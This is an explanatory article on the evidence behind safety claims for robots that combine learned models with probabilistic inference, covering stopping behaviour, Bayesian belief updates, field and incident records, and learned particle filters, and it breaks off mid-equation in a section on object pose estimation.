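# Safety evidence for robots that combine learned models with probabilistic inference

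## What makes everyday settings hard for robots and what a safety claim must state

Safety evidence for robots consists of the tests, measurements, proofs and field records that engineers, buyers and regulators use to judge how likely a machine is to hurt someone or break something. For industrial arms, the practice is old and relies largely on keeping people away from the machine. Robots in homes, hospitals, streets and damaged buildings need a different approach because they work in unstructured settings, where nobody has arranged or listed the objects, people and conditions for the robot in advance. Many of them also use learned models, which are functions (usually neural networks) whose parameters engineers fit to data. One way to make such robots dependable is the hybrid method, in which learned models supply parts of an explicit probabilistic model of the world, or probabilistic calculation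 checks and corrects the learned models' outputs.

### The factory cell and the kitchen

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the international standard for industrial robots, applies to workplaces closed to the public, where all workers are adults. Most robots there that don't need to touch people stand behind fences or other guards. According to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors at OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and surroundings stay constant, but a change to either can alter them. The guarded area therefore protects people both by keeping them away from the robot and by keeping conditions the same as when the robot was tested.

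Homes contain hazards that a robot may not see or expect. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has looped round the handle of a glass pitcher. Even if the arm touches nothing along its path, the cord can drag the pitcher off the table. Both objects are familiar, but the robot's camera may not show that the cord is caught on the handle. A full cup near a laptop also calls for different motion from an empty one, and a folded cloth that wiped up paint an hour ago may look clean. Floors can be more slippery than expected, and people and animals can walk into the robot's path.

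Engineers often add a safety filter, a component that overrides a proposed action when a model predicts it could lead to an unsafe state. The filter can guard only against hazards that its model includes. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of one such system on a four-legged robot, in which the remaining failures came from misreading the scene or misplacing the safety boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

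A disaster site is harder still because the ground may shift, dust can block the sensors, and people the robot must not hurt may be lying under the rubble. Safety standards mostly do not cover such places. The committee draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that need active control to keep their balance, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out homes, underground work, nuclear sites, extreme climates and explosive atmospheres, which include many of the conditions a rescue robot would meet.

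A robot that responds to these difficulties by moving slowly and stopping whenever it is uncertain can cause other problems. Kehler (2025), in *Statistical Runtime Verification for Geometric Motion Planning*, notes that an over-cautious robot in a busy professional kitchen stalls or blocks everyone else's work, and that a slow response in an operating room may compromise the procedure.

### When stopping is the hazard

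For most machinery, the safe response to an emergency is to cut the power. The machine coasts or brakes to rest and stays there, with no computer involved. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) points out that this fails for a walking two-legged robot, which falls over when it loses power. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which it needs a working controller to hold. If the command to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first, and stopping too abruptly can itself make it fall.

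Ding and colleagues built something close to a conventional factory cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a 3 m by 1.5 m space, a conveyor around most of it, and a light curtain across the open side. The robot's task was to carry a one-inch cube. They cut its communication link in four different ways, three times each, and it came to a stable standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of making twelve stops without falling. The team put the worst-case response time to an intrusion at about 1.1 seconds, most of which the robot spends stopping. An intruder walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed assumed in the standard on guard placement, would cover nearly 1.8 m in that time.

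Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, measured stopping on a much larger scale, in simulation. They started the same model of humanoid in postures and speeds taken from recordings of human movement, ordered an immediate stop, and counted how often a learned stopping controller brought it to rest upright. The controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts. In another test, they triggered the stop near the most dangerous moment of 59 motion clips, ten times per clip. The easier clips produced 9 failures in 510 trials, while the three hardest failed in all 30. Forcing an upright stop during a fast run or a jump can be worse than a controlled fall, so they added a runtime monitor (a component that tracks a robot during operation and raises an alarm when failure looks likely), which switches to a damped fall when an upright stop seems impossible.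 The design in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) follows the similar principle that, throughout its task, the robot should stay in states from which a fallback controller can still bring it to a stable end.

Robots must avoid spills as well as keep their balance. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which an arm on a fixed base carried water. A stop planned without accounting for the liquid took 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. Planning for the liquid lengthened the stop to 0.87 seconds and reduced the tilt to 5.3 degrees. A robot carrying hot tea near a person must therefore start stopping earlier to allow for the extra 0.14 seconds.

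### The parts of a safety claim

"This robot stops safely 96.4% of the time" is incomplete as a safety claim because the figure depends on what the robot was doing when it was told to stop. A usable claim looks more like this invented example: in single-storey flats with dry floors, the robot's collisions with people cause injury less than once per 100,000 hours of operation, with 95% confidence.

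The harm here is injury from a blow, so scalds from spilled tea would need a separate claim. The operating domain is the stated range of places, conditions and tasks for which the claim holds. Here it consists of the flats and dry floors, so a wet bathroom lies outside it.

A safety claim must also state a probability and the exposure it applies to, such as an hour of operation or an attempted stop, because the probability can't be interpreted without it. For a conventional emergency-stop system, Ding and colleagues quote a Siemens reference figure of $7.35\times10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 136 million hours. They have no such figure for the humanoid because nobody has established one for its balance controller. Long and colleagues' 3.6% failure rate is per attempted stop, so comparing it with the Siemens figure requires knowing how often stops occur. At a 3.6% failure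 rate, a robot that needs one emergency stop every hundred hours would fail to stop upright about once in 2,800 hours.

Published safety targets can be hard to compare because they use different units. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) mentions $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for aircraft and $5\times10^{-7}$ "per population" for crashes of self-driving cars, a level that half the respondents in a survey would accept. Since the first is a rate per hour and the second a rate per person, nobody can rank them without further data on use.

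The confidence level in a safety claim describes the evidence, not the robot. A procedure with 95% confidence would give a falsely reassuring bound on the failure rate in at most one test campaign out of twenty. The same test results can support a claim of a low failure rate with low confidence or a higher rate with high confidence.

Tsai and colleagues would also have a claim state its assumptions, who may change or bypass the protection, and which recovery remains possible when things go wrong. The last seems most worth adding, because a stop can differ so much between an arm and a biped.

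He and colleagues separate two forms that a claim can take. The deterministic form is

$$\forall s \in Env:\quad (S, s) \models safe$$

Here $s$ is a scenario, meaning a sequence of events in the environment $Env$, $S$ is the robot system, and the line reads: in every scenario, the system meets the definition of safe. One counterexample refutes it. The probabilistic form is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P(s)}\,[f(s)] < \theta$$

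where $P(s)$ is the distribution of scenarios, $f(s)$ equals 1 if the robot fails in scenario $s$ and 0 if it does not, and $\theta$ is a threshold fixed beforehand. The expected value of $f$ is then simply the failure rate.

He and colleagues favour the probabilistic form for robots in open settings, arguing that proofs over every scenario become impractical or too cautious to be useful. The safety claim then depends on $P(s)$, the probability of each scenario. Suppose a robot fails in 1 of 100,000 ordinary errands and in 1 of 100 errands that take it past a toddler. If toddlers turn up in 0.1% of errands, the overall failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. In a household where they turn up in 1% of errands, the same robot's failure rate is about 11 in 100,000. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use.

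Statistical guarantees can also fail when a robot enters a new setting. Conformal prediction, which Long and colleagues used to check their monitor's thresholds, uses held-out data to set a threshold or prediction set with a guaranteed average error rate. The guarantee requires calibration cases and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Moving the robot to a new household with a toddler breaks this assumption.

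An observed failure rate can be misleading for three reasons, and He and colleagues add an error term for each before comparing the rate with $\theta$. The test scenarios may follow a different distribution from the real ones, the sample may be too small, and the robot may behave differently under test, for instance in a simulator. Since nobody knows the true distribution or behaviour, each error needs a bound from some other source. He and colleagues also propose combining the two forms, with a proof for a region of scenarios simple enough to verify and statistics for the rest. Their position paper presents this as a programme of work more than a demonstrated method.

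### Belief and Bayes' rule

All of that concerns what people outside the robot may claim about it. The robot itself has to act on incomplete information, and probabilistic inference gives it a way to do so: computing how likely each possible state of the world is, given the observations and a stated model. The resulting distribution over states is the robot's belief, also called the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the update. For a state $x$ and a sensor reading $z$,

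$$P(x \mid z) = \frac{P(z \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(z)}$$

$P(x)$ is the prior, the belief before the reading. $P(z\mid x)$ is the measurement model, the probability of that reading if the state is $x$. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Take a robot coming up to a tall shelf. From experience, there is a person behind it 1% of the time. A detector fires in 90% of camera frames when someone is there (a foot shows, or a shadow) and in 5% when nobody is. The detector fires. The belief becomes

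$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}\approx 0.15$$

One alarm raises the probability that a person is there from 1% to about 15%, which is lower than most people guess. Empty shelves are so common that false alarms outnumber true ones. In odds, the alarm multiplies 1:99 by $0.9/0.05=18$. If a second alarm is independent of the first, given whether a person is there, it multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the probability to 77%. A third such alarm raises it to 98%.

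Now suppose that one reflection off a steel cabinet caused all three alarms. After the first, the other two would have followed whether or not a person was there, so they add no information and the belief should stay at 15%. If the robot could establish that the cause was a reflection, the belief should drop back to about 1%, but here it has only three copies of one ambiguous alarm. Intermediate cases are more realistic but not much better. The middle column below assumes that one false alarm in five comes from a standing reflection that triggers an alarm in every frame, and that the rest are independent.

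| Alarms in a row | All independent | One false alarm in five from a standing reflection | One cause behind all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 77% | 41% | 15% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% | 15% |

If the robot wrongly calculates a 98% chance that a person is present, it stops unnecessarily, which is a nuisance. The same mistake is dangerous when the robot detects no one. Treating three frames without a detection as independent lowers the estimated chance that a person is present to about 1 in 85,000. If whatever hid the person in the first frame hides them in all three, the correct figure is about 1 in 940.

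Treating frames as independent is an inductive bias, an assumption built into a method that favours some explanations of the data over others. Every method has at least one. In *Safely Integrating Perception, Planning, and Control for Robust Learning-Based Robot Autonomy* (2022), Chou describes how a robot can infer forbidden regions from human demonstrations. The robot assumes that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so any better route the person did not take must break some rule. This assumption lets the robot learn what not to do from safe examples alone, but if the person took a detour out of habit, the robot will infer an obstacle that isn't there. Many sets of rules can fit the same demonstrations, so in one version the robot keeps a belief over the candidates and updates it while working.

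In a hybrid method, a neural network might supply the shelf detector, and Bayes' rule would combine its outputs. The resulting belief is accurate only if the 90% detection rate and the 5% false-alarm rate are accurate. If low winter sun raises the false-alarm rate to 30%, one alarm justifies a belief of only 3% that a person is there, but a robot still using 5% will compute 15%. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated robot computes 15%, a person should be there about 15 times out of 100.

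### Random actions are not a belief

Many newer robots skip the explicit model. A generalist policy, often called a vision-language-action model, is one network trained on many robot tasks that maps camera images and instructions directly to actions. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, observes that learned policies widen what a robot can do while giving weak guarantees about what will happen, whereas explicit structure gives people something to check, under the assumptions of the model. (Whether anyone can write down a good enough model of an open setting is in dispute.)

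Because many such policies draw random noise to generate each action, their outputs vary from one draw to the next, and it is tempting to take the spread as a measure of doubt. The spread mixes two different things. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise that more training data would not remove. For a robot policy, as *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) has it, one source is people demonstrating a task in several equally good ways. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The usual decomposition, as it appears in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), is

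$$\mathrm{Var}(a\mid x,D)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid x,\theta)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb{E}(a\mid x,\theta)\big]$$

with $a$ the action, $x$ what the robot observes, $D$ the training data and $\theta$ here the network's parameters (not the risk threshold). The average runs over all parameter values that the data leave plausible. The aleatoric part, on the left of the plus sign, is the spread within one network. The epistemic part is the disagreement between networks.

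Two networks trained on the same data can show the same combined variance for different reasons. In a familiar kitchen, each might reach for a mug 10 cm to the left or right of centre at random, because people did both in the training data. The variance is 100 cm², all of it aleatoric, and nothing is wrong. In an unfamiliar kitchen, one network might always reach left and the other always right. The variance is still 100 cm², but it is all epistemic because the networks disagree. An engineer with only one of them would see no variance in the unfamiliar kitchen, even though that is the case that should cause concern.

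This is why several of the methods in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compare the outputs of separately trained networks, although one, ACE, measures the scatter of samples from a single policy. Single-network scores sometimes track epistemic uncertainty, but only indirectly. That correlation may fail under distribution shift, where *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies that learn only their own output spread are often overconfident.

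Even a good estimate of the epistemic part measures only uncertainty about which action the training data support. It is not a belief about the world, such as the probability that somebody is standing behind the shelf. A policy can produce widely scattered or perfectly consistent actions without computing that probability. The network's internal activity may contain some trace of it, but random outputs are not evidence that it does.

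Safety evidence for robots comes from incident reports and field records, experiments on perception and control, measurements of calibration, theorems, and probabilistic model checking. Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a stated property holds over all behaviours of a probabilistic model. Hardware trials and simulation add direct counts of failures. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it must connect this evidence to a fully specified claim.

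## Incident reports and field records from deployed robots

Records from deployed robots are valuable because they cover the conditions robots meet in use, which testers have to guess. But few records include everything an engineer needs to calculate and interpret a failure rate: the number of failures, the hours or miles over which they happened, how a failure was defined, who counted them, and whether a person was steering at the time.

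### Hours between breakdowns

The best-known early figures come from rescue and military robots of the 1990s and early 2000s. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, pooled ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle. One study covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and a test office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base, ran the other eight. On average, the robots worked for 6 to 20 hours before something failed. If failures occur at a constant rate, such a robot has a 26% to 67% chance of completing an eight-hour shift without one.

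A failure here means a breakdown, not an injury. In her thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) explains that the threefold range comes from disagreement over what to count. She classifies 44 example failures from 13 studies. Among the human errors, slips (doing the right thing badly) outnumbered mistakes (choosing the wrong thing to do). In one of the studies, 94% of failures halted the robot's task until someone repaired the robot.

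The leading cause of failure changed from study to study. Carlson and Murphy cite one study that found half the failures in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, and another that found 54% in the control system. Other common causes were designs suited to a narrow range of conditions and wireless links with too little range or bandwidth for the operator's video. These robots are long obsolete, so the figures are not estimates for any robot on sale now.

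### Robots that reason about uncertainty underground

DARPA, the US defence research agency, later tested far more autonomous robots in bad conditions in its Subterranean Challenge. Each team had an hour to explore an unmapped mine, building or cave and find objects such as backpacks and phones. Teams scored a point for each object they identified and located to within five metres. One supervisor outside could communicate with the robots within radio range. The team reports describe many breakdowns, but they can't show how often such robots would injure people, because team members had to stay out of the course.

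*NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) describes the software used by one entrant, Team CoSTAR. The system plans from a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the robots and their surroundings, and uses learned detectors to look for the objects. The paper reports over 100 field tests at 17 sites away from the team's laboratory. CoSTAR came second of 11 teams in the 2019 tunnel round and first of ten in the 2020 urban round, where its four robots covered a combined 2.3 km.

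At a trial in April 2019, dust blocked all the cameras on a flying robot within the first few minutes of each run. The robot then relied on its inertial sensors, which track acceleration and rotation, and landed safely. In the tunnel round that August, a drone flew 35 metres in 43 seconds before poor lighting caused a critical error in its estimate of its own position and motion. Flat, featureless walls on one course also disrupted the ground robots' laser-based positioning.

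CoSTAR's defence against such failures has two layers. The first compares motion estimates from different kinds of sensor and discards any that disagree with the rest. The second combines the remaining estimates according to their modelled errors. Agha and colleagues use both layers because some failures are "unknown unknowns", for which nobody has specified a probability. Bayes' rule cannot account for a fault that the measurement model leaves out, so the first layer is meant to catch such faults before they affect the belief.

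Agha, Otsu and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Addendum to NeBula* that complete failure becomes increasingly rare as more kinds of estimator run in parallel. This depends on the estimators failing for different reasons. Adding radar or wheel sensors helps because dust affects them differently from cameras, whereas another camera would add little.

Many of the contest's failures were unrelated to the robots' probabilistic beliefs. In one competition, limits in USB drivers and network bandwidth restricted the flow of CoSTAR's sensor data. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) traces a problem in one run to the robot's computer model, from which the team had mistakenly omitted the communication units on the robot's back. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes a run in which a software bug repeatedly sent a robot home, until the supervisor gave up on autonomous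 exploration and steered by hand.

Team MARBLE's four robots had two failures during the one-hour final. According to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), one robot lost its computing hardware, probably because it wasn't protected well enough from vibration, and a four-legged Spot slipped on a slick rock and fell. The fall might count as a failure of prediction (the planner misjudged the rock) or of control (the legs didn't recover), and the description doesn't make clear which. The failures reduced the fleet's utilisation to 73%. If that means the share of available time that the robots spent working, they worked for about 2.9 robot-hours in total. With two failures in that time, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from one every 12 hours to one every 25 minutes. MARBLE's robots may therefore have been much less reliable than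 the machines of twenty years earlier, or about as reliable, and one run isn't enough data to determine which.

Human supervision also makes these records look better than they would if the robots had worked alone. MARBLE's supervisor scored five objects that the detection software had missed. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search missions, some with operators who could step in and some without. Nearly all of the higher-risk safety events happened in the missions without such operators, because nobody could prevent a failure or limit the damage. A failure rate measured under supervision therefore can't be used as the unsupervised rate. CoSTAR completed four cave runs, averaging 400 metres, in which the operator only started the mission, but four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate.

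Agha and colleagues believe that reasoning about uncertainty made CoSTAR's robots more reliable, and their account of the dust landing gives a plausible mechanism. The rankings don't help much in testing this. Team CERBERUS finished sixth and fifth in the two rounds where CoSTAR came second and first, but won the final, as *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports. Teams also differed in robots, sensors, radios, money and practice, and each changed its system between rounds. Nobody tested the claim directly by running CoSTAR's robots through the same courses without belief-based planning.

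### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars have the best field evidence of any robot that works among the public, because they have driven many miles and their crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its crash data come from the reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires of every operator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its own analysis of earlier data in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

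| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Period | up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| What counts | a crash with any reported injury | a crash that a person would typically report to the police |
| Waymo crashes | about 182 | 64 |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.67 | about 1.3 |
| Compared with human drivers | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is sound, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because both analyses rely on crash reports Waymo filed and mileage it volunteered.

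About a third of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would drop from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rate for crashes with a serious injury or a death, and it reports 95% fewer of these than human drivers, or 55 fewer crashes. Those figures imply that Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

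The type of crash counted matters more in some cities than in others. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The figures don't contradict each other, since they also cover different periods and use different methods, but a buyer would judge the cars' safety very differently depending on which one they saw.

The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers covers surface streets, not freeways, in cities with no appreciable snow, so it supports a claim only about those conditions. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it isn't necessarily safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's cars can also request information from a remote worker in confusing situations, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and their support staff together. Waymo doesn't report deaths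 separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison.

The record also pools every software version. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes for its first 5 million miles, it would add between three and four crashes to a total of about 182, and the headline figure would barely change. A long record is therefore good evidence about the versions that drove most of the miles but weaker evidence about a new release. Waymo doesn't rely on the record to judge new releases and evaluates each one separately before deployment.

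For other companies, even a basic crash rate is unavailable. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and ten involving Zoox cars, but neither company published its mileage. The researchers also had to clean the crash data heavily, including removing hundreds of duplicates. They judged that only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough for a person to have reported.

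Waymo's safety record can't be credited to hybrid inference in particular. Its driving software is proprietary, and the crash data would look the same whether the safety came from explicit probabilities, better sensors, cautious speed limits or extensive training. Separating these factors would require driving the same car over the same streets with one part removed, which would put any passengers at risk.

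### Humanoids at public shows

There is no data on humanoid robots comparable to the car data. In mid-2026, their makers said they were unaware of anyone whom one of the machines had seriously hurt or killed, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. Yet on 12 November 2025, a humanoid at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, had kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). Chinese newspapers were reporting the case in August 2026. The makers may not have known about it or may not have considered it serious, so their statement is weak evidence that there were no serious injuries or deaths.

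A staff member was operating the Xiangyang robot by remote control. The museum said he misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly. But OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior". A count of autonomy failures based on that database would wrongly include this incident. By the museum's account, the incident is mainly evidence about operator training and barriers, but it also means that nothing on the robot prevented it from kicking with a child in range.

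The magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) looked into the trade behind such shows in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026). An amusement-park manager says in the article that anyone who can afford a robot can start a business with it, and that operators have no common standard to follow. The museum had described its own operator as still in training.

A person was at least partly in control in several other cases:

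- In December 2025, a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer during a test in which it copied human movements, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).
- In March 2026, a robot operated by a tutoring centre's employee frightened a woman in her seventies in Macau. She went to hospital feeling unwell, but police told reporters that the robot never touched her, as SOL's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026) relates.
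- In September 2026, a robot in China kicked the remote control out of its developer's hand. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) says he was unhurt. Holding a remote suggests supervision, though not that he commanded the kick.

The control mode in the other incidents is unclear. Adevărul also describes a shop robot in Saratov, Russia, that made kicking movements at a customer who had pushed it, and notes that programming, contact sensors or a remote operator could each explain the video. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes an incident in Tianjin to "a programming or sensor error", which are different faults. In June 2026, a robot performing martial arts in Xinjiang struck a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database records that there were no clear barriers and that the boy's mother reported no serious harm.

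The Shaanxi case of March 2026 shows how easily an unverified cause can end up in an incident summary. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026) reports that a dancing robot's arm hit a boy standing beside its cordoned area. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) adds that the robot "failed to detect the child", which would make it a perception failure. But a robot replaying a fixed dance may not be running any person detection. In that case its perception didn't fail, and the fault lies with whoever let a child stand within reach of its arm.

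Hardware failures are easier to recognise. A day after Unitree launched its H2-X in 2026, one of the robots landed a sideways jump badly at a public show, and its lower right leg came off at the joint, according to Lebanon24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!* (2026).

We can't calculate an injury rate from these eight encounters with people, because nobody has published how long deployed humanoids worked near people. SOL cites an estimate of about 15,000 humanoid installations worldwide in 2025. If each robot worked near people for between 100 and 1,000 hours, the total would be between 1.5 million and 15 million hours. The number of injuries is just as uncertain, since incidents in viral videos get reported and a bruise in a warehouse usually doesn't. A rise in reports also wouldn't prove that the robots are getting worse, because they may simply be used more. 中国新闻周刊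 quotes a market estimate that Chinese robot rentals would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to over 10 billion in 2026, so incidents could multiply even if the risk per show fell.

Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, mentions injuries, fires and deaths connected with workplace robots but gives no hours of exposure, so accident rates cannot be calculated from the article. Accidents with conventional arms and warehouse vehicles are also weak evidence about the safety of a humanoid running learned models.

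Some humanoids have little exposure to people. Mint describes robots from the US company Agility working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, while the international safety standard for such machines isn't due until mid-2028. If nobody gets hurt there, the cage will be the main reason. Agility says its newer model, Digit 5, detects people and moves aside, stops or sits down. To show that this works as well as a cage, the company or its customers would have to publish the hours Digit 5 spends near people, along with every injury and near miss.

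## Experiments on perception: neural networks inside Bayesian estimators

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of probabilistic inference, which field records can't separate from the effects of better sensors or more practice. They do so by running two versions of a system that differ in one part on the same sensor data. The experiments in this section do this for perception, which means working out from sensor readings where the robot or the objects around it are. The comparison is usually with an end-to-end network, which maps sensor readings straight to an answer without an explicit probabilistic model. Most of the work dates from 2018 to 2023, so the end-to-end networks tested are no longer current.

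These experiments measure errors in position, not harm. A robot that locates a cup to the millimetre can still knock it over, so a good result supports only one of the assumptions behind a safety claim.

### Filters trained through the whole loop

A Bayes filter updates the robot's belief every time the robot moves and takes a new reading. A particle filter stores that belief as a list of guesses, or particles, each of which is a complete possible state, such as "in the north corridor, facing east". Jonschkowski, Rastogi and Brock (2018), in *Differentiable Particle Filters*, built one in which neural networks supply the models. Each cycle has three steps:

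1. Predict: move every particle according to the robot's last action, plus random noise from a learned network.
2. Weight: score each particle with a second network, which compares it with the new camera image.
3. Resample: draw a new list of particles, copying each old one in proportion to its weight.

For particle $i$ at time $t$, with state $x$, action $a$ and sensor reading $z$, the first two steps are

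$$x_t^{i}\sim p(x_t\mid x_{t-1}^{i},a_t),\qquad w_t^{i}=\ell_\theta(z_t,x_t^{i})$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the learned measurement model. The main inductive bias is that states persist: the robot is where it was a moment ago, plus the movement it has just made. The steps build this in, so the networks don't have to learn it. The filter also treats each image as independent of earlier ones once the robot's position is known. The same assumption caused the trouble with the reflection off the steel cabinet.

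To train the filter, Jonschkowski and colleagues ran it on recorded trips with known positions and adjusted all the networks together to minimise

$$L(\theta)=-\log \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{bel}(x_t^{*};\theta)\big]$$

Here $x_t^{*}$ is the true state and $\mathrm{bel}$ is the belief, with each particle blurred into a small bell curve so that the belief has a value at the true state. Training needs the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter changes the loss. Resampling blocks the gradient because the filter either copies a particle or drops it. The gradient therefore covers only one cycle, so training ignores how a model's errors affect later cycles.

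The main test used three simulated mazes without distinctive textures, so many places looked alike. It compared the filter with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), at the time a standard network for sequences, which had the same image-processing layers. An estimate counted as wrong if it missed by more than the length of an average step. With all 1,000 training trips, the LSTM was wrong 6.0% of the time in the second maze, and the filter was wrong 1.6% of the time. Part of the gain came from giving the filter the robot's equations of motion, since its error rate was 2.7% when it also had to learn those.

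A second test matters more for safety. Jonschkowski and colleagues trained both systems on a robot that explored the maze and tested them on one that took the shortest path to a goal, then did the reverse. The LSTM's error rate rose above 80% in both cases, while the filter's was 5% in the first and 26% in the second. If the robot moves faster in long hallways, an LSTM can learn to recognise a hallway from the speed, which fails once the robot drives differently. The filter can't learn to do this because it uses actions only in its motion model. Its 26% error rate is still high, and Jonschkowski and colleagues think the cause is that a robot taking shortest paths never visits some parts of the maze. The filter's built-in assumption that states persist doesn't help it interpret images of places missing from its training data.

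Training through the whole loop also changes what the learned models represent. When the team trained the motion model separately, its noise matched the real errors in the robot's measured movement. When they trained it through the loop, the model overstated the noise but tracking improved, probably because widely spread particles allow for other errors. An engineer therefore can't treat the learned noise level as a measure of wheel slip.

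### When no particle is near the truth

Particle filters can lose the true state. If the belief gives 1% probability to the robot's real location and the filter draws each new particle independently, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 particles is at that location after resampling. With 1,000 particles, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Once no particles remain there, later images can't restore them, because weighting only compares existing particles. The robot can then become confident in the wrong location.

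Jonschkowski and colleagues reduce this risk by adding fresh particles based on the current image, but the share of fresh particles falls by 30% at every step, to about 4% by the tenth step and 0.1% by the twentieth. If somebody carried the robot to another room after that, the filter would have little chance of recovering. The counter-hypothetical particle filter, which Olson and colleagues introduced in 2023 for tracking objects, sets the share of fresh particles from the data instead. A second function scores how strongly the reading contradicts each particle, and the filter replaces more particles when the evidence against them outweighs the evidence for them across the whole set.

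Another remedy is to place the particles better to begin with. A basic particle filter moves its particles before using the new reading, so many land where the reading makes them implausible. Srivastava and Darve (2026), in *Learning to Bias*, train a network $q_\theta$ that uses the new reading to propose where each particle should go. The filter corrects for the proposal when it calculates the weights:

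$$w_t^i \propto w_{t-1}^i\,\frac{p(z_t\mid x_t^i)\,p(x_t^i\mid x_{t-1}^i)}{q_\theta(x_t^i\mid x_{t-1}^i,z_t)}$$

The numerator measures how well the particle fits the reading and the robot's motion. Dividing by $q_\theta$ corrects for the network proposing some states more often than others, so if the network makes a state five times as likely to be sampled, each particle there gets a fifth of the weight.

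This correction limits the harm a bad network can do. An error in $q_\theta$ wastes particles, but with enough of them the belief still approaches the one that the motion and measurement models imply, as long as the network gives some probability to every state those models allow. The correction does not fix errors in a learned measurement model, so adding particles only brings the belief closer to the wrong answer.

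In simulated localisation problems, Srivastava and Darve's filter made better use of its particles and gave more accurate beliefs than standard particle filters, with a modest increase in computing time. The filter requires known formulas for the motion and the sensor, and engineers rarely have a sensor formula for camera images. The test data came from the same formulas that the filter used, so the results don't show how well it works when those formulas are wrong.

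### Proposing a pose and checking it

A robot that picks up an object needs its pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for orientation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *GRIP*, find it in two stages, using a colour image $Z_r$, a depth image $Z_d$ (which records the distance to each point) and a 3D model of each object. For an object of type $o$ with pose $q$ and a bounding box $b$ in the colour image, they split the problem as

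$$P(q,b\mid o,Z_r,Z_d)=P(q\mid b,o,Z_d)\;P(b\mid o,Z_r)$$

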